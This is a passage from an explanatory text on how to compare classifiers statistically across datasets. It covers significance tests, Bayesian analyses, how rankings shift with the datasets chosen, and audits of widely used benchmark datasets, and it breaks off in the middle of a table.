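The most familiar test for a mean gap is the paired t-test, which divides the mean gap by its standard error. Demšar raises three objections. Gaps on different datasets may not be comparable, since two points on Wine may not mean the same as two points on Yeast. With few datasets, the test also requires the gaps to be normally distributed, and there are too few gaps to check this. Finally, the test is sensitive to outliers.

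The last problem can make a better result look worse. Suppose a method leads by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 points on six datasets. The mean lead is 2 points and the t-test gives p = 0.003. If the last lead were 15 points instead of 3, the mean would double to 4, but p would rise to 0.13, because the large lead increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean.

The sign test avoids all three problems by counting only wins and losses. If two methods are equivalent, each is equally likely to win on any dataset. Six wins out of six then have a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, and five wins out of six have a p-value of 14/64, or 0.22. The sign test can therefore give a significant result on six datasets only if one method wins on all of them. Even a method that is better on 80% of all datasets has only a 26% chance of winning on all six.

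Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as a compromise. It ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their direction, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. The result is significant if the smaller sum is low enough. A large gap counts for more than a small one, but an extreme gap can't dominate the result. In one example, tuning a decision tree improved its AUC on most of 14 datasets. The ranks of the improvements added up to 93 and those of the deteriorations to 12. The improvement was significant because 12 is below the limit of 21 for 14 datasets.

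To see how the tests behave on real scores, Demšar repeatedly drew ten datasets from a pool of 40, which included Wine, Yeast, Car and Balance. The Wilcoxon test almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test, and the sign test was much weaker than both. This experiment couldn't show how often the tests were wrong, because nobody knows which method is truly better across such datasets.

The Wilcoxon test's advantage over the sign test disappears on six datasets. The table gives exact two-sided p-values, assuming no ties:

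| Datasets | No losses, either test | One loss, sign test | One loss with the smallest gap, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.016 |

With five datasets, neither the Wilcoxon test nor the sign test can reach 0.05, even if one method wins on all five by a wide margin. With six, a single loss, even by 0.1 points, prevents significance. Seven is the smallest number at which the Wilcoxon test can give a significant result despite a loss. Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test is slightly too lenient. It lists five wins out of five and seven out of eight as significant at the 5% level, but their exact p-values are 0.063 and 0.070.

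Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on the individual dataset, to try to exclude lucky ones. Demšar argues that this can discard overwhelming evidence. If one method beat another on all 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, luck could explain any single win but not all of them, yet none would be counted.

### Tests for several methods

A study of five methods involves ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level makes at least one false alarm much more likely. For such studies, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their mean ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. With $M$ methods and $D$ datasets, two mean ranks must be at least this far apart:

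$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6D}}$$

CD stands for critical difference, and $q$ is a tabulated value that grows with the number of methods. For five methods $q$ is 2.728, so on six datasets

$$\text{CD} = 2.728\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 6}{6 \times 6}} \approx 2.5$$

Mean ranks of five methods range from 1 to 5. With six datasets, a method with a mean rank of 1.5, which is first or second on nearly every dataset, would differ significantly only from methods with a mean rank of about 4 or worse. Detecting a difference of one rank would take 38 datasets. The formula is also only approximate here, since by Demšar's rule of thumb the Friedman test's usual approximation requires more than ten datasets and more than five methods.

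For the four random networks on three datasets, the critical difference in mean rank is 2.7, and the largest possible difference is 3. The networks' mean ranks differ by at most 1.3, so the data are nowhere near enough to separate them.

A researcher who only wants to compare one new method with four existing ones needs four comparisons instead of ten. This lowers the required difference in mean rank on six datasets from 2.5 to 2.3. In Demšar's example of four decision-tree variants on 14 datasets, making fewer comparisons changed the result. The fully tuned tree had a mean rank 1.18 better than the untuned one. The Nemenyi test, which compares every pair, required a difference of 1.25, but comparing each variant only with the untuned tree required 1.16. The lower threshold is justified only if the researcher chooses the comparisons before seeing the scores.

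### Noise within one dataset

Finding out which method is better on Yeast itself has a different difficulty, because scores from different splits of one dataset aren't independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their rows. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, describe the usual correction, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the gaps over $n$ test folds, the corrected standard error is

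$$\text{SE} = v\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between folds, which the correction sets to one divided by the number of folds. For ten-fold cross-validation, the second term is 1/9. Repeating the procedure ten times gives 100 test folds, and the corrected standard error is 3.5 times as large as one that treats the folds as independent. More repetitions shrink only the first term, so by this approximation, repeated ten-fold cross-validation is never more precise than nine independent measurements.

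In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured where such noise comes from on five deep-learning tasks covering images, text and protein fragments. They varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time, using 200 random seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, although many studies vary nothing else. The total noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

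On the three classification tasks they checked, a simple formula predicted the noise from data sampling well. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and makes independent errors on $n$ test rows, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. This is 2.8 points for an accuracy of 97% on 36 wines and 2.9 points for 57% on 297 Yeast rows. Yeast's greater difficulty offsets its larger test set, because scores vary most when accuracy is near 50%. Part of this noise cancels out of the gap between two methods if both use the same test rows.

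Repeated runs help only if they vary the important sources of noise. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs with different starting weights was at best about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning. An average over many random seeds can therefore be much weaker evidence than a reader would expect from the number of runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues also note that many machine learning papers use only three to five datasets, which is too few for the tests that Demšar recommends. They mention an alternative by Dror and colleagues (2017), which accepts a new method only if it improves on every dataset, after correcting for multiple tests. This works well with few datasets because each one can provide strong evidence about how the methods compare on it. But it answers the first question once for each dataset and leaves Question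 9 open, because a method could certainly be better on all six datasets and still be worse on most others.

### Bayesian comparisons

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should stop using significance tests for these comparisons. Readers often mistake a p-value for the probability that two methods are equally good. Two different methods almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough data a test will find even a trivial gap significant. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, since there may have been too little data.

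Some researchers propose calculating three probabilities: that the first method is better by more than 1 point, that the second is better by more than 1 point, and that the two are within 1 point of each other. They call the range within 1 point the region of practical equivalence. The 1-point limit is a convention, and a researcher can choose another.

One study used 54 UCI datasets to compare naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, with a method that relaxes this assumption. On Wine and Yeast, a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets gave p-values of 0.67 and 0.58, which allow no conclusion. Bayesian analysis led to the conclusion that the two methods were practically equivalent on both datasets. On a hepatitis dataset, the difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.048) but almost certainly smaller than 1 point.

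With its chosen prior, this Bayesian analysis produces a probability curve for the mean gap that is numerically the same as the one behind the t-test, so it extracts no more information from the scores. Its advantage comes from comparing that curve with a 1-point region instead of with zero.

That analysis treats each dataset separately. For Question 9, Corani and colleagues developed a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true gaps on all datasets come from one distribution and estimates its center, spread and shape. It then predicts the gap on a future dataset. The calculation draws thousands of plausible distributions and finds the most likely of three outcomes under each: a lead for the first method, practical equivalence or a lead for the second. It reports how often each outcome is the most likely. A result of 95% for equivalence means that equivalence is very probably the most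 common of the three outcomes, not that 95% of new datasets will have gaps below 1 point.

In simulations with a typical gap of half a point, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of cases with 50 datasets. The hierarchical model found practical equivalence in about 40% of cases and never found a difference, but it was less likely than the Wilcoxon test to detect gaps only slightly above 1 point.

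The model also improves the estimate for each dataset by pulling it toward the average of all of them. In a simplified version, the estimate for dataset $d$ is

$$\hat g_d = w\,g_d + (1-w)\,\bar g, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where $g_d$ is the measured gap, $\bar g$ is the average gap and $\sigma_n$ is the noise that remains after cross-validation. If the true gaps vary by 3 points and the noise is 1.5 points, $w$ is 0.8. A measured gap of 5 points, where the average is 1, becomes an estimate of 4.2. In a simulation with five datasets, this roughly halved the mean squared error. But the simulated gaps were all close to either 0.5 or 2 points, which makes pulling them together unusually effective. With the same noise and gaps that vary by 3 points, the formula gives a reduction of only 29%.

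A Bayesian analysis of six datasets has only six observations of how the gap varies. Suppose the observed mean gap is exactly zero and the standard deviation is 3 points. With a normal model and a standard noninformative prior, the probability that the true mean gap is within 1 point of zero is only 55%. A more informative prior could raise this figure, but much of the conclusion would then depend on the prior.

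Even strong evidence that two methods are equivalent on average doesn't make them interchangeable. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (Wainer, 2016) used two-class versions of most of the datasets from the comparison of 179 classifiers. The best three methods were a random forest, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and gradient-boosted trees, and the Nemenyi test found no significant differences between them. A Bayesian analysis of variance gave an 83% probability that the random forest and the support vector machine were practically equivalent, meaning that their error rates differed by less than 1.12 percentage points. That threshold was the median change in error when a good classifier's training and test halves were swapped.

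Wainer's model has no term for the interaction between method and dataset, so the 83% applies only to the average gap across datasets. The probability also depends on the statistical model. For the support vector machine and the boosted trees, it rises from 64% to nearly 100% in a version of the model that allows for more outliers.

### What the datasets are a sample of

All of these calculations for new datasets assume that the study's datasets are a random sample from a larger population. Boulesteix and colleagues explicitly adopt this assumption for simplicity but doubt that it holds, since researchers may look for data in a favorite database that doesn't represent the whole field. Wainer likewise writes that the results should generalize if the UCI datasets are samples of real-life problems.

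There is little reason to think that the six datasets are a random sample of classification problems. People donated datasets to UCI for their own reasons, and nobody drew them from a list of all such problems. Car and Balance each list every combination of attribute values, labelled by an artificial rule. If Jamain and Hand are right that people tend to abandon unpromising datasets, hard problems are underrepresented. A significant result on six UCI datasets is therefore evidence about datasets that resemble those six, but the test doesn't show which other datasets are similar enough for the result to apply.

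The datasets may not be independent either. Wainer's 115 include four tasks about bridges in Pittsburgh, four about fish eggs and three about plants. A method that does well on one bridge task will probably do well on the others, so the effective sample is smaller than 115 and the p-values are too low.

Choosing datasets with the results in mind causes a more serious problem. In one part of the experiment with 40 datasets, Demšar gave datasets that favored a given method a higher chance of being sampled. The tests then found differences more easily, although the methods and the pool of datasets were the same. A significance test can't distinguish a better method from a favorable selection. Boulesteix and colleagues add that researchers can produce a similar bias unintentionally by adjusting a new method until it works on the datasets they later report.

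Random sampling is possible if the population is a concrete list. A researcher could draw 70 datasets at random from all the classification tasks on OpenML that meet stated criteria, and the standard error would then apply to that list. No test on the scores can show whether the list represents the problems users have.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. A simple version is that all methods have the same average accuracy on rows outside the training set, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the rows. This can seem to make the search for a better classifier pointless.

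Car's table contains every possible row. Suppose a method trains on 1,382 of the 1,728 rows and predicts the other 346. Each test row could belong to any of four classes, so there are 4³⁴⁶ ways to label the test rows, and the training labels rule out none of them. Whatever class the method predicts for a row, it is right in exactly a quarter of these labellings. Every method's accuracy therefore averages 25% over all the labellings, even if the method always predicts the class that looks least likely.

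The theorem is correct, but almost all of those labellings are noise, in which two nearly identical cars are no more likely to have the same label than two very different ones. Real datasets aren't like that. If Car's labels had been drawn at random, an accuracy above 35% on 346 test rows would be extremely rare, but the best of the five tree learners reached 96.7%. Some methods can be better than others on the datasets people actually collect, and only experiments can show which.

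The theorems do rule out a method that is better on every conceivable dataset. Boulesteix and colleagues cite them for this reason and recommend that researchers choose datasets that reflect their intended area of application. If the chosen datasets share a property that suits the new method, researchers should limit their claim to data with that property.

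## What happens to rankings when the datasets change

The previous section's formulas predict how much a comparison depends on its datasets. A researcher can check this directly with a large score table by drawing two small collections of datasets from it, ranking the methods on each, and measuring how well the rankings agree.

The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of methods that two rankings put in opposite order:

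$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0 on average. For example, the order of the four random networks from earlier, from best to worst, is edRVFL-FIS-C, Fuzzy BLS, RVFL, edRVFL on Balance and edRVFL-FIS-C, edRVFL, RVFL, Fuzzy BLS on Yeast. The same network is best on both datasets, but the other three are in reverse order, so three of the six pairs disagree and tau is 0.

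Tau gives every pair of methods equal weight, so it can stay high even when the top-ranked method changes. With ten methods, swapping the best two reverses one of the 45 pairs and leaves tau at 0.96.

The ranking from a small collection agrees with the ranking from the whole pool partly because the two share datasets. Comparing two collections with no datasets in common avoids this problem, but if they are the same size, each can contain at most half the pool.

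### Splitting 108 tables in half

*STRABLE* (2026) applies this design to 108 tables in which some columns hold text, such as names, codes or product descriptions. The tables come from 33 sources in eight fields, and each has at least 500 rows. Most of the tasks (76) are regression. The paper evaluates 445 pipelines, which usually turn the text into numbers and pass the result to a learner such as gradient-boosted trees or a tabular foundation model.

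They estimated the stability of the ranking in four steps:

1. Draw two collections with no table in common, rank the pipelines on each, and compute tau. Repeat with other draws and average the results.
2. Do this for several collection sizes, up to 54 tables each. At 54, the average tau was about 0.86, so the two halves disagreed on 7% of pairs.
3. Fit a theoretical curve to these averages and extend it to collections of 108 tables. The curve gives about 0.90.
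4. Convert this into the expected agreement between the ranking on 108 tables and the "oracle" ranking, which is the ranking by average score over the whole population of such tables. The result is about 0.93, or 3.5% of pairs in the wrong order.

Only the second step is a measurement. The 0.93 depends on a model, and the reported range is 0.90 to 0.95 under different assumptions in the last step. The population is also an idealization. It is an endless supply of tables like the 108, which are treated as a random sample from it, and it doesn't include every kind of dataset.

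### Why two collections disagree more with each other than with the truth

The model behind the curve is close to the two-way model from earlier. Each pipeline has an average score over the population, and its score on any one table differs from that average because of luck and how well the table suits the pipeline. The model has no separate term for a table's difficulty, but difficulty cancels out when pipelines are compared.

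Take two methods whose true mean gap is $\Delta$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap across datasets. If the mean gap on $N$ datasets follows a normal distribution, the collection puts the two methods in the right order with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two independent collections disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. For a true gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3 points:

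| Datasets | One collection has the wrong order | Two collections disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 33% |
| 24 | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| 54 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Two collections of datasets rank a pair of methods differently when exactly one collection has the order wrong. If errors are rare, this happens about twice as often as a single collection gets the order wrong. For methods that are almost tied, both rates are near 50%, so their ratio is close to 1. Averaged over all the pairs in *STRABLE*, the ratio was about 1.41.

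Ranking two methods correctly is much easier than showing that the ranking is correct. In this example, six datasets give the correct order 79% of the time, but as the previous section showed, they have only about a 10% chance of giving a significant result.

Finding the best method can also take fewer datasets than getting the whole ranking right, because the two closest methods may be in the middle of the ranking. In a simplified version of the model, the number of datasets needed to order two methods is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them. If the best method leads by 1 point and the closest pair elsewhere is 0.2 points apart, getting the full ranking right takes about 25 times as many datasets as finding the best method. If the top two methods are nearly tied, finding the best one still takes many datasets.

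### What a collection of six would give

*STRABLE* prints agreement with the oracle for 27, 54 and 108 tables: 0.863, 0.903 and 0.931. The shortfall from 1 is 0.137, 0.097 and 0.069, so it shrinks by about 30% with each doubling. In other words, it is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and halving it takes four times as many tables. Extending this pattern down to small collections gives a rough estimate for six:

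| Tables | Agreement with the oracle | Agreement between two collections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (extrapolated) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 12 (extrapolated) | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 108 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

By this estimate, a ranking from six randomly chosen tables would put about 15% of pipeline pairs in the wrong order, and two such rankings would disagree on about 21%. Such a ranking would therefore usually separate strong pipelines from weak ones, but it would be much less reliable for pipelines that perform similarly, which are the ones researchers tend to argue about.

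The study also ranked the pipelines within each field and compared the result with the ranking on all 108 tables. Several of the fields are small, so they offer a check on the extrapolation:

| Field | Tables | Tau with the full ranking | Rough estimate for a random collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 4 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Commerce | 5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Food | 6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 9 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
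| Education | 10 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Infrastructure | 18 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Economy | 26 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Health | 30 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The main text gives slightly higher values for two fields, 0.27 for food and 0.54 for education. Six of the eight fields are within 0.07 of the estimate, so the extrapolation is at least plausible. Food is the clear exception. When the researchers drew 200 random subsets of the same size for each field, only food fell below the range that covered 95% of them. They attribute this to product reviews with an unusually varied vocabulary.

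None of this applies exactly to Wine, Yeast and the other four UCI datasets, which contain no free text. Tau also depends on which methods are compared. A pool with many weak pipelines has many pairs that would be ordered correctly on any collection of datasets, so its tau will be higher than that of a few close competitors on the same datasets.

### The kind of dataset can matter more than the number

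*STRABLE* found the lowest agreement between rankings when it split the tables by a property. Tau was only about 0.09 between the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most. Each third has about 36 tables, and by the same extrapolation, rankings from two random collections of that size should agree at about 0.83. Splitting by the number of distinct values in the text columns had almost as large an effect (tau of 0.15). A researcher who collected 36 tables of short codes could therefore get a stable ranking that barely predicts the ranking on tables of long descriptions.

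Data preparation affected the rankings less. Changing how the pipelines handled missing values produced a ranking with a tau of 0.83 against the original, and no change in preparation lowered tau below about 0.7.

In *Random forest versus logistic regression*, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) compared only two methods and found that their results also depended noticeably on the criteria for including datasets. Random forest was more accurate than logistic regression on about 69% of 243 two-class datasets, and its accuracy was 2.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.8).

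That confidence interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. With random collections of six from this pool, logistic regression would have the higher average accuracy roughly 13% of the time. Counting wins gives a similar picture:

| Result on six random datasets | Probability |
|---|---|
| Random forest wins on all six | 11% |
| Random forest wins on four or five | 62% |
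| Three wins each | 20% |
| Logistic regression wins on more | 8% |

Even with a true lead of almost three points, the random forest would fail to win on a majority of datasets in more than a quarter of six-dataset collections. The sign test requires six wins out of six, so it would detect the difference in only about one collection in nine.

Macià and colleagues argued in *Learner Excellence Biased by Data Set Selection* (2013) that researchers often use small collections of datasets without analysing them first, so some property of the data may favour one method without anyone noticing. The paper proposed describing datasets with measures of complexity, both to plan experiments and to explain the results. These measures can reveal that a collection contains only one kind of problem.

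The phrase "benchmark lottery" comes from outside tabular data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed that the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods compare on widely used machine learning benchmarks, including ones for language and images. "Lottery" implies that rankings change by chance, so the name is less suited to *STRABLE*'s result for short and long text, where the order changes systematically and drawing more tables of the same kind wouldn't help.

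### Anomaly detection on 690 datasets

Anomaly detection is the search for unusual rows, such as fraudulent payments or readings from a failing machine. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ranked seven algorithms while varying the datasets, the performance measure, the algorithms' settings and the random seed. They normally drew 100 datasets from a pool of 690 for each configuration of the benchmark.

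Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 configurations. Klüttermann and colleagues write that it takes at most eight random configurations to find one in which a competitive algorithm wins. This is best read as an average, because an algorithm that wins one configuration in eight has only about a two-in-three chance of winning at least one of eight random ones.

Of the other two algorithms, HBOS, which scores rows using a histogram of each feature, came first once, and CBLOF, which uses clusters, never did. A researcher who tries many configurations can therefore make a good method look like the best one, but can't do the same for a poor one. This fits the formula for $p$ above, in which the choice of datasets matters most when the gap is small compared with its variation.

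The 10% figure reflects more than dataset choice. In some configurations the algorithms also had randomly chosen settings, so an algorithm may have lost because its settings were bad. To separate the causes, Klüttermann and colleagues varied one choice at a time and calculated the standard deviation of each algorithm's mean rank. The choices of datasets and settings had the largest effects. The performance measure had a smaller effect, and the random seed had almost none.

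They put the typical instability at about 0.34 ranks, more than a fifth of the 1.51-rank spread between the best mean rank, 3.37 for nearest neighbours, and the worst, 4.88 for CBLOF. With six datasets, the figure would be much larger if the seven algorithms finished in random order. Each algorithm's rank on a single dataset would then have a standard deviation of 2, and its mean rank over six would have a standard deviation of 2/√6, or about 0.8, which is more than half the spread in the study.

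Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets when enough computing power is available, which reduces the instability to about 0.2. Adding more datasets beyond that helps less and less, because the effect of the settings remains. This number depends on their algorithms and on how much instability they consider acceptable. Fewer datasets are enough to rank methods that are further apart in performance.

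### Subsets chosen by difficulty

A researcher might hope to do better than random by keeping only the most informative datasets. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, tried this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The classifiers play the part of students, and the test rows are the questions. In the version they used, a classifier of ability $\theta$ classifies a row correctly with probability

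$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the row's difficulty, $c$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing, and $a$ is the row's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong classifiers from weak ones. If $a$ is negative, stronger classifiers are more likely than weaker ones to get the row wrong.

They fitted the model to 60 of the 72 classification datasets in OpenML-CC18, a curated list, and used the fitted probabilities to calculate a score for every classifier on each dataset. They then treated each dataset as a chess tournament in which the classifier with the higher score wins each game, and updated each classifier's rating after every tournament.

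The final order of the six real classifiers depended on which datasets they used. One half of the collection contained the 30 datasets whose rows varied least in difficulty, and the other half contained the remaining 30:

| Place | Least variation in difficulty | Most variation in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random forest | Support vector machine |
| 2 | Neural network | Neural network |
| 3 | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
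| 4 | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
| 5 | Decision tree | Decision tree |
| 6 | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes |

Four of the 15 pairs changed order, which gives a tau of 0.47. But part of the change may come from the rating system, because its ratings depend on the order of the tournaments. Cardoso and colleagues also rated the classifiers twice on all 60 datasets, once in order of increasing discrimination and once in order of increasing difficulty. The support vector machine won the first time and the random forest the second. Tau between those two rankings is also 0.47, even though the datasets were the same.

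The scores are also doubtful because they can rank a perfect classifier below imperfect ones, which no sensible measure of ability should do. Cardoso and colleagues included an artificial classifier that gets every row right, and it finished behind five of the real classifiers on the half with the most variation. They trace the problem to rows with negative discrimination, on which a wrong answer raises a classifier's score.

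The difficulty values are also hard to interpret. The Pima diabetes dataset has a value of −1.69 and the Cancer dataset −1.49, so Pima counts as slightly easier. Yet the lowest published error on Pima in Hand's table was 19.8%, and the Cancer dataset's creators estimated an error of 2.5% for their best classifier. One possible reason is that 120 of the 139 classifiers behind the difficulty estimates were neural networks with between 1 and 120 layers, so the values may mostly describe what separates deep networks from shallow ones.

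Cardoso and colleagues conclude that half of the datasets can evaluate classifiers about as well as the full collection. They preferred the half with little variation partly because its ranking looked the most consistent. That ranking is therefore weak evidence that the random forest is best, since they chose the half partly for giving the expected order.

### TabArena and TabReliBench

Zhao and colleagues compared how the tabular foundation models ranked on TabReliBench with how they ranked on the public TabArena leaderboard as of October 5, 2026. The top models were largely the same, but several swapped places.

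They suggest that developers may have fitted their models too closely to TabArena, but that differences in the datasets or testing procedure could also explain the changes. The comparison can't separate these causes. It also can't isolate the effect of new datasets, because TabReliBench caps the number of rows and trains on only half of them.

Changing the performance measure had a similar effect within TabReliBench. For classification, the models with the best mean rank were LimiX-2 for accuracy, the latest TabPFN for the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and Causilo for the gap between confidence and accuracy. All 11 foundation models kept their lead over the conventional entries for the squared error, and all but one kept it for the gap between confidence and accuracy. As in anomaly detection, the division between stronger and weaker methods was much more stable than the order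 within the leading group.

### Whether a well-chosen small collection can preserve a ranking

Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, give the best reply to these results. They looked for small collections that reproduce the ranking on a full benchmark. Using 112 datasets of labelled time series and 35 methods, they found that five well-chosen datasets reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. (Spearman's correlation compares the positions of the methods in two rankings. It is usually higher than Kendall's tau, so this doesn't mean that five datasets beat *STRABLE*'s 108.)

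The selection used only properties of the datasets, such as size, class balance and statistics of the series. One successful strategy, farthest-first, starts with an unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. Another clusters the datasets and takes the most typical one from each cluster.

Random selection was a stronger competitor than the 0.95 suggests. Gusev and Zaytsev report the area under each curve for collections of 2 to 20 datasets, and dividing by 18 gives the average correlation over those sizes:

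| Field | Datasets | Methods | Random selection | Farthest-first (cosine distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Careful selection helped in the first two fields and made no real difference in the third. It can also preserve the overall ranking but get first place wrong. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection did clearly worse than random selection on mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the top of the ranking (an average of 0.44 against 0.64).

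An unlucky selection of datasets can also give much worse results than the average. Gusev and Zaytsev calculated how many datasets each combination of strategy and dataset description needed to reach a correlation of 0.90. For time series, the median was five datasets when they used the average result and 11 when they used the unfavourable end of the 95% interval. For recommender systems, no combination met the stricter standard with 20 datasets or fewer.

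If 35 time-series methods have scores on all 112 datasets, a researcher with a new method can run it on five or ten of them and estimate where it ranks. This works best if the new method resembles the old ones. A very different method may do badly on a kind of dataset where the first 35 all scored about the same.

Selecting datasets by their properties is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know the full ranking. In principle, that person could choose five datasets without running any methods. But Gusev and Zaytsev found out which selection strategy and which properties worked by comparing the results with the full ranking. Their table shows each strategy with the set of properties that performed best for it. A researcher in a new field can't make that comparison and has no way of knowing whether the field is more like time series or recommender systems.

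In an experiment with artificial data, farthest-first selection raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.97 when the dataset descriptions closely reflected what determined the ranking. When noise obscured most of that information, it reached 0.89, against 0.88 for random selection. The strategy therefore works only if datasets with similar descriptions also produce similar rankings of the methods.

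There is some evidence that meta-features don't help in choosing ordinary tables for a benchmark. In TabReliBench, they barely predicted which foundation model would do relatively well on a new dataset. Those models are unusually alike, so choosing tables by their meta-features might work better for comparing a mixed group of trees, neural networks and linear methods. Until someone tests this on tabular data, a researcher who can use only a few tables has no proven way to choose them that beats drawing at random from a large and varied pool.

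## How researchers choose datasets and what is wrong with the usual ones

Most researchers reuse a handful of datasets from earlier papers rather than drawing them at random from a large pool. Many of the reused datasets are old, artificial or poorly documented.

### How many datasets papers use, and how old they are

Kohli, Feurer and colleagues counted the datasets in recent papers on deep learning for tabular data in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking* (2024). To avoid choosing the papers themselves, they used a list of 30 from Sebastian Raschka's blog and included 27 of them in the count. The table compares these 27 with 215 papers from 2008 to 2010 that Macià and colleagues surveyed.

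| Datasets in the main experiments | Papers from 2008–2010 | Deep-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 to 10 | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| 11 to 30 | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| More than 30 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Mean | 8 | 11.7 |

Kohli and colleagues write in their summary that the average study used fewer than ten datasets. That is true of the median, which is seven, but not of the mean, because two papers used 40 and 69 datasets. Of the 26 papers that tested classification, 12 used six or fewer classification datasets. Small collections are also common outside tabular data. Kohli and colleagues cite a survey of two large machine learning conferences, in which 44% of papers at one and 50% at the other used three to five datasets.

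The deep-learning papers and two OpenML collections supplied 187 usable classification datasets. Half were more than 20 years old, three quarters dated from 2012 or earlier, and none was newer than 2021. The most popular were Covertype (1998), in 12 collections, and Adult (1996), in ten. Car appeared in four, Wine, Balance and Cancer in two each, and Yeast and Rice in none, so this part of the field mostly relies on other old datasets.

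To test whether a dataset's age affects how methods rank, Kohli and colleagues ran 11 methods on the datasets, sorted the datasets by age, and ranked the methods within each window of ten consecutive datasets. Four different tree ensembles ranked first at various points on data from 1998 to 2012, and a neural network ranked first around 2014. This is weak evidence that age matters, because rankings from only ten datasets vary a lot by chance. If the 11 methods were ranked at random on each dataset, each method's mean rank over ten datasets would have a standard deviation of about one place.

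Poor documentation is a clearer problem. Three different datasets are called Higgs, and a credit dataset called FICO or HELOC exists in several versions. Kohli and colleagues couldn't trace the origin of two regularly used datasets. Some other datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, are images stored as tables, and specialized image networks work far better on them than any tabular method. Critics say that researchers should stop using Adult and four other well-known datasets.

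### What an audit left of 1,053 datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through the datasets of 13 earlier benchmarks, which had 1,053 different names between them. Two of the researchers investigated each dataset by hand, and they kept 51, or about 5%. A dataset had to meet ten criteria:

1. No other dataset in the collection covers the same task.
2. A random split into training and test rows suits the original application.
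3. The data didn't start out as images, text or another form that may need specialized methods.
4. The data come from a real random process and not from a formula or simulation.
5. Someone published the data for a real prediction task.
6. There are between 500 and 250,000 training rows.
7. No earlier processing has irreversibly leaked the answers into the features.
8. The license allows scientific use.
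9. A program can download the data and their description.
10. The task raises no obvious ethical concerns.

Duplicates were one of the main reasons for exclusion. The audit found 254 alternative versions of other datasets, including 118 made from physics equations and 62 from one family of test functions. Many datasets were too small. Of the 142 tiny ones with a known publication date, only four appeared after 2010. Near the end, 119 datasets had met every other criterion, and the one about random splits removed 68 of them. The curators stopped checking a dataset at its first clear failure, so these counts don't show how many datasets had each problem.

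Screening kept 17 of the 187 datasets that Kohli and colleagues used, nine of the 72 in OpenML-CC18, and none of the eight in TabReD. TabReD's datasets failed because its designers deliberately chose tasks in which a model trained on the past has to predict later cases, and a random split is wrong for such tasks. Their exclusion doesn't mean that the data are bad.

None of the six UCI datasets is among the 51. (The list includes Wine Quality, but not Wine.) The curators' splits use two thirds of the rows for training, so the published criteria suggest the following reasons:

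| Dataset | Training rows | Criterion it appears to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 119 | Size |
| Yeast | 989 | Unclear, perhaps the third, since its features come from protein sequences |
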